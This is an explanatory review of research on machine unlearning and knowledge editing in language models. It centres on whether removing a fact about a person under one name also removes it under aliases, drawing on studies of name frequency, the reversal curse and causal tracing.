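# Whether Unlearning a Fact Under One Name Removes It Under Others

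## Names, facts and what it means to remove one

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some specified knowledge, without training a new model from scratch. In language models that knowledge is often a fact about a person, and most people have more than one name. The Brazilian footballer Pelé, for example, was born Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Suppose a language model answers "Brazil" when asked for Pelé's country of birth. An engineer applies an unlearning method, using questions that all contain the name Pelé, until the model answers that it does not know. The engineer then asks for the country of birth of Edson Arantes do Nascimento. If the model answers "Brazil", the method has changed its answer to one way of asking the question, and the model may hold the fact just as it did before.

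A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of longer ones. "Pelé" takes up one or two tokens and the birth name takes up several, usually with none in common. For each token, the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (a vector) that changes a little at each of a stack of layers. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it produces its answer one token at a time. What the layers do depends on the weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which works somewhat like a lookup table. The vector that enters it, the key, determines which stored information it adds to the hidden state.

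Anything a model can say about Pelé without consulting an outside source comes from its weights, but no single weight stands for Pelé. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find and delete an entry. Nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in a model's weights.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Pelé, born in, Brazil). The subject is an entity, such as a person, place, organisation or work, and it can have many names. Its canonical name is the one that a dataset treats as standard, usually the title of the Wikipedia article, and any other name is an alias. For their dataset RedirectQA, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) collected aliases from Wikipedia's redirect pages in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization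 in Large Language Models*. These aliases vary in how closely they resemble the canonical name. Some are spelling variants ("J M Coetzee" without the full stops), and others are birth names ("Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder), stage names ("Jack Back" for the DJ David Guetta) or initials ("NYT" for *The New York Times*). Nicknames, such as "Notorious RBG" for the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and names in another script, such as "Пеле", resemble the canonical name even less. Pelé has several kinds of alias. His family called him Dico, Brazilians called him O Rei ("the King"), and an error on his birth certificate put "Edison" into many documents.

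A description, such as "the only player to win three men's World Cups", identifies an entity without naming it. Descriptions often appear in multi-hop queries, which are questions that require chaining two or more facts, such as "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?"

Lists of aliases are messy. Wikidata, the public knowledge base that supplies many of the triples in this research, gives each entity one main label and any number of "also known as" names. *ParaNames 1.0* (2024), a collection of entity names in more than 400 languages, leaves out these extra names because many fit the entity only loosely. Donald Trump's, for example, include John Barron and David Dennison, pseudonyms he has used. Different people can also share a name. At least four other footballers have played as Pelé, and "the King" means Elvis Presley to most English speakers. A method that targeted everything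 attached to the string "Pelé" would therefore affect the wrong people and still miss "Edson".

Someone who wants a fact removed from a model generally wants it removed for the entity, whichever name is used. If a method removes the fact under only one name, people can easily get around it by using an alias. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Whether the article applies to trained models is disputed, but a request under it would concern the person, not just one spelling of their name.

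### Editing, unlearning, suppression and removal

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for one fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) represents an edit as (e, r, o) → (e, r, o′), where the subject e and relation r stay the same and the object o changes to o′. If e′ is an alias of e, then (e′, r, o) should also become (e′, r, o′). In the paper's example, an edit to the musician Prince's siblings should also show up when someone asks about Prince Roger Nelson. Alias transfer is the degree to which a change under one name takes effect under another.

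Unlike editing, unlearning does not install a new answer. It uses a forget set, the texts or questions used to remove knowledge, and usually also a retain set, which protects everything else. In practice, the difference between unlearning and editing is small. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) treats unlearning as an edit that changes the answer to "Unknown" for every fact about an entity, such as the actor Jackie Chan.

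A model that answers "Unknown" may still hold the fact. Suppression stops the model from stating the fact in response to some prompts, while removal takes the information out of the weights. Bogen and colleagues find that "unlearning" is used for both goals and point out that most methods for generative models are designed for suppression. Suppression can leave the weights unchanged. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes interventions on the prompt, the hidden states and the scores the model uses to pick its next token.

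A model that stops stating a fact may still contain it, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to explain why. It splits a model into a backbone, which produces the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a secret can push the information visible in the output close to zero, but the information in the hidden states is unchanged because it depends only on the backbone. Aliases offer a way to look for this remaining information from outside the model. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) includes test prompts that use only nicknames, stage names or shortened names, to catch methods that have merely suppressed the canonical name.

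There is a further ambiguity in what the engineer is trying to undo. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two targets that the literature tends to mix. Let D be the training data, A the training procedure, S the forget set, and C all the examples in D that express the fact or concept, so that S is a part of C. Then:

- untraining aims at a model that nobody could tell apart from A(D ∖ S), a model trained on everything except the forget set;
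- unlearning, in their strict sense, aims at A(D ∖ C), a model that never saw any example of the concept.

Training involves chance, so the comparison is between probability distributions over models. For untraining, a standard definition requires that for every set R of possible models

Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

where U is the model after the procedure, and that the same inequality hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match.

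For a famous person, untraining and unlearning are very different targets. Suppose S is twenty web pages that give Pelé's country of birth. Thousands of other pages give it too, so a model trained without those twenty would still answer "Brazil", and untraining them correctly means changing almost nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues measure an example's effect with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model predicts the example correctly when it was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. For any one page about Pelé's birthplace, the score is likely to be near zero. Unlearning the fact requires much more, because C includes the pages that mention only Edson Arantes do Nascimento. If an alias still works, unlearning has failed, but untraining has failed only if a model retrained without S would not have answered. For an obscure person whose address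 appears on a single page, S and C are the same, so the two targets are too.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also want stricter terms, but they reserve "machine unlearning" for the target that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They treat removing an entity as a separate policy problem, because a request such as "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, raises a related difficulty about the reference model: if a model is to forget that Joe Biden is a politician, it is unclear how it should identify him instead. These are fair objections to the wider target. Nobody can list every page in C, and few can afford to retrain a large model without them. The alias question still belongs to the wider target, because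 a person who asks for a fact to be removed is rarely thinking of particular web pages.

### Three accounts of how a model stores a fact

What the engineer should expect on asking about Edson depends on how the model stores what it has learned.

A language model might keep one shared record that all the names lead to. Knowledge bases work this way. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), which covers how people build them, describes a step that gives "Elvis Presley", "Elvis" and "The King" a single entry. Without that step, two entries for the same man can carry different dates of death. Nobody performs this step on a language model, but training might produce something equivalent, since storing a fact once takes less space than storing it under each name. If so, changing the record would change the fact under every name.

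Alternatively, the model might keep a separate record for each name, because it learned "Pelé … Brazil" from some sentences and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento … Brazil" from others. An edit under "Pelé" would then leave the record under his birth name unchanged. We can also test this account without editing the model, since how well it answers under an alias should depend on how often that alias appeared in training and not on the entity's other names.

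If records are partly linked, each name uses some shared machinery and some of its own, so a change under one name partly carries over to the others. Nishida and colleagues reach a similar view by questioning unmodified models, whose factual memory they call "neither purely surface-specific nor fully surface-invariant". Partial carry-over can take different forms, however. An edit that takes effect on 60 of 100 alias questions might have changed 60 names completely and 40 not at all, or it might have weakened the old answer under all 100 names, but only enough to flip it in 60. An average hides this difference, so results for each kind of alias are more useful.

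All of these predictions assume that the method changes the stored fact. A method may instead interfere with the route from the name to the fact, and then the picture shifts:

| How the model stores the fact | The method changes the stored fact | The method only blocks the name "Pelé" |
|---|---|---|
| One shared record | Changed under every name | Changed under "Pelé" only |
| Separate records | Changed under "Pelé" only | Changed under "Pelé" only |
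| Partly linked records | Changed under some names, or a little under all | Changed under "Pelé" and perhaps under names that look like it |

If a model still gives a fact under someone's birth name after unlearning it under their better-known name, it might have a separate record for each name, or one shared record that it can no longer reach from the better-known name. The alias test alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to look inside the network. A change that carries over to the other name is more informative, particularly after an edit. If an engineer edits Pelé's birthplace to Portugal and the model then also answers "Portugal" for Edson Arantes do Nascimento, something in the model must connect the two names. A missing answer after unlearning is weaker evidence, because a method that damages the model generally will also make it fail on aliases.

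### When an alias test counts

Testing a fact under a second name is informative only if the model knew the fact under both names before unlearning. If it never connected Edson Arantes do Nascimento with Brazil, its failure to do so afterwards is not evidence that the method worked. Cohen and colleagues therefore scored a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit and the edit itself had worked. For GPT-2, a small early model, 29 per cent of the test questions on recent facts passed this filter, against 71 per cent of those on popular entities. For the much larger GPT-3, the figure on popular entities was 94 per cent. The questions covered several kinds of knock-on effect besides aliases, but the figures give an idea of how much ignorance, without the filter, would be counted as an effect of editing.

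The filter keeps only the aliases a model already knows well, and these may also be the ones most strongly linked to the canonical name. Alias transfer could therefore look better on the remaining questions than it would across all of a person's names.

The test also needs an untouched copy of the same model as a control, answering the same questions in the same wording. Even unedited models give different answers to slightly different phrasings, so without the control there is no way to tell how much of a change comes from the method. For unlearning, a model that never learned the fact is also a valuable reference, because it shows how low a score should go. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) included such a reference. Many of the unlearned models matched it on the phrasings used in unlearning, but on new phrasings of the same facts, those models were on average 2.82 nats (a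 logarithmic unit) below the never-learned level, which means they still held knowledge that a paraphrase could bring out. Between 77 and 87 per cent of the candidates from methods that penalise the unwanted answers failed the check on new phrasings. Methods that altered the weights more directly carried over better to new wordings, but damaged knowledge that should have stayed. These experiments changed the phrasing and not the name, but a name that the forget set never contained is at least as far from the training wording as a paraphrase.

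The never-learned reference also matters in Pelé's case because a model that had never heard of him could well guess Brazil from "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", which is recognisably Portuguese. "Pelé" is a much weaker clue, so the same answer can be a memory under one name and a guess under the other. A better test fact would be one that neither name hints at, such as his father's nickname, Dondinho.

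Refusals can mislead in the opposite direction. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about a footballer will pass any alias test, so the test also has to include questions about other players and other facts. The unlearned model should answer these as well as the untouched copy does.

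## What models know about the same person under different names

Any alias test needs a control model that has not undergone unlearning, because such models already answer differently when a question uses another name for the same person. Until recently, almost nobody had measured how often this happens. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) cites one earlier benchmark that accepted several names for the answer, but reports no earlier analysis of alternative names for the subject of the question.

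Nishida and colleagues began with a pilot on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights and public training data. They took questions from PopQA, a widely used set about entities of varying popularity, and asked each one under the canonical name and under aliases that lead to the same Wikipedia article. In 23.7 per cent of the resulting 14,489 pairs, the model got one question right and the other wrong:

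| | Right under the alias | Wrong under the alias |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the canonical name | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong under the canonical name | 608 | 6,775 |

The 23.7 per cent disagreement rate makes the model look more consistent than it is, because two wrong answers count as agreement, and nearly half of the pairs are counted this way. The model was right under the canonical name in 7,106 pairs, but in 40 per cent of those it was wrong under the alias. An alias test that didn't check the model's answers before unlearning would therefore mistake these failures in an unmodified Pythia-12B for removed facts. Only the 4,285 pairs with two right answers, 30 per cent of the total, are useful for testing whether a change under one name carries over to another.

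The outcomes under the two names are still related. The model was right 49 per cent of the time under canonical names and 34 per cent under aliases. If the outcomes were unrelated, they would differ in about half of the pairs at those rates, twice as many as actually did. Some of the agreement doesn't require knowing the person, though. A question about which sport someone plays has few plausible answers, and a model can guess the same one under any name.

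### Which names change the outcome

For the main study, Nishida and colleagues used RedirectQA, their dataset of aliases from Wikipedia redirects. A reader who looks up "NYT", for example, lands on the article about *The New York Times*. Editors label many redirects by type of alias, such as "from birth names" or "from initialisms".

Some redirects are not names for the article's subject. For example, a book's title may redirect to the article about its author. The researchers therefore hand-picked 33 redirect categories that reflect real variation in names, and joined these redirects to fact triples from Wikidata covering 16 relations, such as occupation. They excluded entities that share a canonical name with another entity, and aliases that are also the main English name of something else. The dataset has 14,672 facts, each paired with the entity's canonical name and at least one alias.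 This gives 30,560 name-fact pairs, 15,888 of which use an alias. Each pair appears in two wordings of the question.

This cleaning makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes much of the ambiguity of real names, and could easily exclude a nickname like "the King". The researchers also cut back the largest categories so that missing accents and capital letters would not dominate the dataset. An average over RedirectQA therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on the names people actually use.

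The experiments covered 13 models. Ten come from three families with public training data (Pythia, OLMo 2 and OpenSciRef), and the others are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt opened with 15 worked examples about other relations, all using canonical names. An answer counted as right if it contained any accepted name of the correct object.

Small changes in spelling had the least effect. Pythia-12B gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo, changed the outcome more often, and alternative names and abbreviations changed it most often. Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ", but answered "actor" for his pseudonym, Jack Back. Initialisms were especially hard. Long versions of a name were easier, possibly because they keep some of the words or meaning of the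 canonical name.

Larger models within a family were usually more consistent, though not in every category, and GPT-4o-mini also changed its answers. The second wording of the questions gave much the same pattern. None of the 13 is a current frontier model, so the rates may be lower in the strongest systems of late 2026. The models had to answer immediately, which left no room to work out who the person was. Those the researchers ran themselves were limited to 15 tokens.

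A model sometimes answers correctly when given a person's alias but not when given the canonical name. Asked which sport José García Castro played, Pythia-12B answered "baseball", but it correctly answered "soccer" for Pepillo II, his playing name. One such case could be a lucky guess, since a Spanish nickname hints at soccer, but the pilot had 608 of these pairs, along with 2,821 in which only the canonical name got the right answer. A dataset's canonical name may not be the one people write. The Russian labels in Wikidata, for example, put the surname first ("Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich"), which *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* describes as bureaucratic in tone. An engineer who builds a forget set around a canonical name may be targeting a name under which the model can barely recall the fact.

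One possible reason for the failures is that the model has not learned that the two names refer to the same entity. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair they added two false ones, one with a single character changed and one with a similar but different entity. The model accepted 33 per cent of the true pairs and rejected 71 per cent of the false ones, an average of 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Its accuracy was about the same for initialisms and long names, although the two behave very differently in the fact questions. Evidently, a model can recall a fact when asked about it under an alias without being able to confirm that the alias is one. The yes/no format may also have lowered the score, since Pythia was not trained to follow instructions.

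### What the frequency of a name predicts

If a model stores a separate record for each name, its accuracy under a name would depend only on how often that name appears in the training data. With one shared record that every name reaches equally well, only the entity's total frequency across all its names should matter. Nishida and colleagues could check both predictions because the training data of ten of the models is public.

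They ran an entity linker, a program that matches stretches of text to Wikipedia articles, over the Pile (the roughly 300 billion tokens on which Pythia was trained) and over a sample of similar size from OLMo 2's data. This gave two counts for each name in the dataset:

- *entity frequency*, the number of times the entity appears under any name the linker recognises;
- *name frequency*, the number of times it appears under exactly this name.

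The analysis excluded every name that the linker never found, which left 4,284 pairs of a name and a fact for the Pile. It then correlated the logarithm of each count with accuracy. For Pythia-12B's answers under aliases, the correlation was 0.196 for entity frequency and 0.146 for name frequency.

These figures can't settle the matter alone, because the two counts rise together. Entities that people write about a lot tend to have more common aliases too. A partial correlation deals with this by removing from both accuracy and one count whatever the other count predicts, and then correlating what remains. If X is entity frequency, Y is accuracy and Z is name frequency, then

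ρ(X, Y | Z) = (r_XY − r_XZ · r_YZ) / √[(1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)],

where each r is an ordinary correlation. The published values imply that the two counts correlate at about 0.46 for aliases. Putting that in gives (0.196 − 0.46 × 0.146) / 0.878, or about 0.147, which matches the published 0.146 up to rounding.

Suppose two birth names each appear fifty times in the training data, and one belongs to a world-famous singer and the other to a minor one. Separate records predict about the same accuracy for both. A positive partial correlation for entity frequency means that the famous singer's birth name tends to do better, so the model must be getting some help from text that uses other names. The results for two of the models show how the balance varies:

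| Names tested | Entity frequency, with name frequency held fixed | Name frequency, with entity frequency held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, canonical names | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, aliases | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| Pythia-12B, aliases found more than 10 times | 0.165 | 0.053 |
| OLMo 2 32B, canonical names | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, aliases | 0.065 | 0.114 |
| OLMo 2 32B, aliases found more than 10 times | 0.071 | 0.100 |

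The first column of figures is evidence against fully separate records for each name. Entity frequency kept a positive, statistically significant association with accuracy in all ten models, for both canonical names and aliases.

The evidence against one fully shared record is weaker. For canonical names, name frequency has no additional effect once entity frequency is fixed, as expected if the record is shared. For aliases, it usually has some effect, but in Pythia-12B that effect is no longer distinguishable from zero once the rarest aliases are removed. In the OLMo 2 models, the effect remains after the same check. Changes in outcome between names are stronger evidence, because they would not occur if the model could reach the record equally well from every name. They could still occur with one shared record, though, if the model often fails to reach it from rare names.

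All of these correlations are small. A partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy that name frequency leaves unexplained. The entity linker also makes mistakes, and controlling for an inaccurate count does not fully remove its influence, so part of the apparent effect of the entity could be a leftover effect of the name. The consistency results compare only whether answers were right, so two different wrong answers count as consistent. The researchers did not test whether two names lead to similar hidden states in the models.

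The counts also don't reflect whether the fact appeared near the name. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, marked which entity each mention in English Wikipedia refers to, then trained 12 small models on the text without the marks. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of whether a model answered a question correctly, better than counts of either one alone. Nobody has yet repeated the RedirectQA analysis with a count of how often each alias appears alongside the answer, which would be a sharper test of whether models keep separate records for different names.

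### How a fact becomes attached to a name

Researchers have trained models on text they wrote themselves to find out why a model can recall a fact under one name and not another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. Each biography had one sentence for each of these six facts and used the full name only in the first. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies, taught it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

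With one biography per person, the model reproduced the first token of each fact in the text with over 99 per cent accuracy, but it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of questions about the held-out people. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6 per cent.

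The explanation lies in what the model attached each fact to. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's facts from the model's last hidden states at different points in a biography. After the model trained on a single biography of each person, the employer became readable only just before the text stated it. The model had learned something like "born on this date, studied at this university, therefore works at this company", which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. After it trained on varied biographies of each person, all six facts were readable from the start, when the model had seen little more than the name. The classifiers' accuracy at reading facts from the name alone closely tracked the model's accuracy at answering questions.

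In one variation, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced every "she" or "he" in the biographies with the person's full name and changed nothing else. With two biographies per person, a classifier reading at the first point could identify the start of the employer's name for 3.0 per cent of people when the text used pronouns, and for 99.6 per cent when it repeated the full name. A model can therefore be trained on text that clearly states a fact about a person and still barely associate the fact with that person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li did not give anyone a second name, but the most direct extrapolation is that a fact stated only under an alias would be associated with the alias.

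Gottesman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary text. For each pair of subject and answer in PopQA, they worked out how often the training data named both explicitly, as in "Donald Trump", and how often it referred to at least one implicitly, by an alias such as "the 47th president" or a pronoun. Their model with a billion weights answered more accurately when a larger share of the mentions were explicit. The difference was slight for facts that appeared between 10 and 1,000 times and larger for more frequent ones. They couldn't make the comparison for facts that appeared ten times or fewer, because every mention was explicit.

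This is a correlation, and the implicit category includes both aliases and pronouns, so the result doesn't show the effect of aliases alone. The researchers suggest replacing implicit mentions with explicit ones and training again. Allen-Zhu and Li had already done roughly that with pronouns in their invented biographies, and the effect was far larger than any visible in Wikipedia. Real text about well-known people is already varied, so explicit names may add less.

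The same project shows how hard it is to find all the text about one entity by searching for its names. Gottesman and colleagues compared their marked index with ordinary string searches. As they retrieved more passages per entity, the precision of a case-insensitive search for every Wikidata alias fell to 27 per cent. A case-sensitive search for the canonical name alone had a precision of 84 per cent, and the marked index stayed above 97 per cent. Aliases such as "Buffalo", which can mean a city, a football team or an animal, bring in many irrelevant passages. Anyone who builds a forget set by searching for a list of aliases will have the same problem.

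Training on text about famous people can also improve what a model learns about obscure ones. Allen-Zhu and Li took a group of invented people with one biography each and added another 100,000 with five varied biographies each, as stand-ins for celebrities. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although its training text had not changed. Training on the celebrities seems to have taught the model to attach facts to names in general. The benefit depended on the two groups' texts being similar, and adding ordinary books and Wikipedia pages did not produce it. A model trained on many texts linking birth names to stage names might likewise become better at linking them for everyone, but this experiment did not test that.

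### From one name to the other

Some facts never appear in the training data under a person's alias. To answer questions about them that use the alias, the model needs a link from the alias to the name the facts appear under. Training text often states this link, as in "Pelé was born Edson Arantes do Nascimento". The order of the names in such a sentence matters.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned existing models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Thirty facts always put the name first and another 30 always put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When new questions followed the order seen in training, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion weights) scored 50.0 per cent on name-first facts and 96.7 per cent on description-first facts. In the reverse order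 it scored 0.0 and 0.1 per cent, and gave the correct name no higher probability than a randomly chosen one.

This happens because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a model that predicts text from left to right learns from "A is B" to predict B after A, but not A after B. The sentence about Pelé's birth therefore trains the model to predict "Edson" after "Pelé", but an alias question requires it to predict "Pelé" after "Edson". Biographies that open with the full birth name and add "better known as Pelé" train this second direction. The order a model has seen more often will vary from person to person.

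However, the model can answer a question about Edson's country of birth without writing "Pelé", since it only has to reach the same fact. The reversal experiments measured whether a model could produce a name, so it is an inference that the same one-way links limit what it can look up without writing anything.

The models in the original tests are now outdated. GPT-4, the strongest of them, could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers called the GPT-4 result tentative because they could not see the model's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in models they trained from scratch. For Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), they also wrote biographies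 in which the person's name first appears in the second, third or last sentence, so that the model has to predict it from the facts.

Later work has found several remedies. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because word frequencies are so uneven that rare facts may appear in only one order however much text there is. Their remedy is to train on all the text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but entity names left intact. For the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversed questions.

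Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the training text in its normal order and added seemingly uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A one-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when trained on the forward facts alone.

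A proof for a one-layer transformer, a heavily simplified language model, explains the effect. The model stores facts in a matrix, and training tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of total size, that still gets the training examples right. Training on forward facts alone leaves the entries for reversed questions uninformative, so every candidate answer gets the same score. Adding the identity sentences forces other entries to be positive, and the smallest matrix that fits both the facts and the identity sentences also favours the correct reversed answers. The proof assumes that inverse relations, such as "husband" and "wife", point in exactly opposite directions inside the model. Nobody has tried this training method with a person's two names, but the result suggests that sentences about identity can change which facts a model retrieves.

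A model that answers in both directions may still hold two records. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of training that hide words and ask the model to restore them. On the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments, BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, scored 86.4 per cent on reversed questions. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a standard left-to-right model trained on a masked passage followed by the full one, scored 45.0 per cent. Both fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. The models had apparently learned the reverse direction as an extra task rather than inferring it from the forward fact.

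Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the vectors inside the feed-forward networks when the models answered a fact forwards and backwards, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its own reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the results fit two separately stored entries, although their test would miss a nonlinear connection. If that holds for facts in general, removing a fact in one direction may not remove it in the other, even when the model answers correctly both ways.

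A more direct test teaches a model something under one name and asks about it under another. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) did this with seven invented chatbots. Some training sentences described what each chatbot does, such as "The Pangolin AI answers in German". Others linked the chatbot's name to what the paper calls an alias, such as "Latent released Pangolin", where Latent is an invented company. No training sentence about a chatbot's behavior contained an alias. The model then had to reply to ordinary questions as "Latent's AI assistant" would, in this case in German. These aliases are descriptions, so the test is closer to asking about Pelé as "the footballer from Santos" than as "Edson".

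After training on 300 paraphrases of each chatbot's description, GPT-3 behaved correctly 17 per cent of the time when the prompt used the chatbot's name, against about 2 per cent for a model without that training. Without the paraphrases, it did no better than noise. When the prompt used an alias instead, the best model, LLaMA-13B, behaved correctly only 9 per cent of the time, even though the training data included worked examples for other chatbots that spelled out the step from alias to name.

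The 9 per cent probably understates how much the models had connected. The models had to act on a description, which the researchers found much harder than recalling it. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions when prompted by name. With one particular prompt, the GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions under Pangolin's alias, which only a link between the two sets of sentences can explain. With seven tasks and such low scores, one successful task changes the average a lot.

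Berglund and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged the models to write out their reasoning before answering, and these gave no significant advantage. Their models, from the original GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, had not been trained to follow instructions. Writing down who a person is may help a current model that reasons at length much more, because the link between the names is then in its context. In the reversal experiments, GPT-4 easily reversed a statement that was in its prompt. A model that fails to give a fact about Edson Arantes do Nascimento when it must answer at once may give it after first writing that Edson is Pelé.

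## How a name becomes a person inside the network

To see whether two names lead to the same stored information, researchers have to trace how a model processes each name through its layers. Nishida and colleagues did not look inside their models.

Take the prompt "Edson Arantes do Nascimento was born in". Each token starts as a fixed vector, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. Each layer then adds two contributions to the token's hidden state:

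h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here h_i(l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a_i(l) comes from the part of the layer called attention, and m_i(l) comes from the feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Each of attention's many heads adds to a token's hidden state a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it.

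A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at "Edson" is the same whether the next word is "Arantes" or "Silva". The last token of the name is the first that can take in the whole name. In the earliest layers, its hidden state represents little more than the end of "Nascimento", a common Portuguese surname, and attention has to bring in information from the earlier tokens. "Pelé" is only one or two tokens, so attention has much less to combine.

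### Tracing a fact to the last token of a name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
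2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved hidden state back in its place.

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large value means that this one state carries much of the information needed to produce the right answer.

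The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

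Restoring only a feed-forward contribution at the last name token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only an attention contribution there recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored a clean hidden state while holding the feed-forward contributions at that token to their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept it, so the feed-forward networks in between must be essential. The researchers hypothesise that these middle layers receive a vector identifying the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Their editing method, ROME, relies on this hypothesis and ties a new fact to the key that one name produces.

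*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how the model then retrieves the requested fact. The researchers used GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-weight GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each that the model already completed correctly. In their main experiment, they blocked the last token of the prompt from drawing on chosen earlier tokens for several layers in a row. Blocking access to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking access to the other words, such as "was born in", lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the person.

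To see what information a name's last token holds, Geva and colleagues converted its hidden state into a ranking of words, using the step that normally produces the model's output. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The share of the 50 highest-ranked tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the share at other positions. Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward updates cut this share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30 per cent.

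The hidden state at the end of a name therefore mixes many attributes, and the answer rarely ranks near the top of the words in it. Its average rank was about 1,000th. Attention in the upper layers extracts the answer. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top word in at least one attention update to the last token. When the researchers gave attention the name's hidden states from the earliest layers, before the attributes had built up, this happened up to 50 per cent less often.

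They also found that in 30.2 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked one of the name's own tokens to the answer. This shortcut depends on which name is used, since a head that links the token "Pelé" to "Brazil" does not help with a prompt that contains only "Edson". The percentages are approximate because they were calculated from the head's weights and raw embeddings, while in use the head receives hidden states that earlier layers have already changed.

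### How later work has revised this account

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It repeated the tracing on four models and found the same two important locations in all of them, an early site at the last token of the subject and a late site where the answer appears. The early site was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that recall is spread over more of the network.

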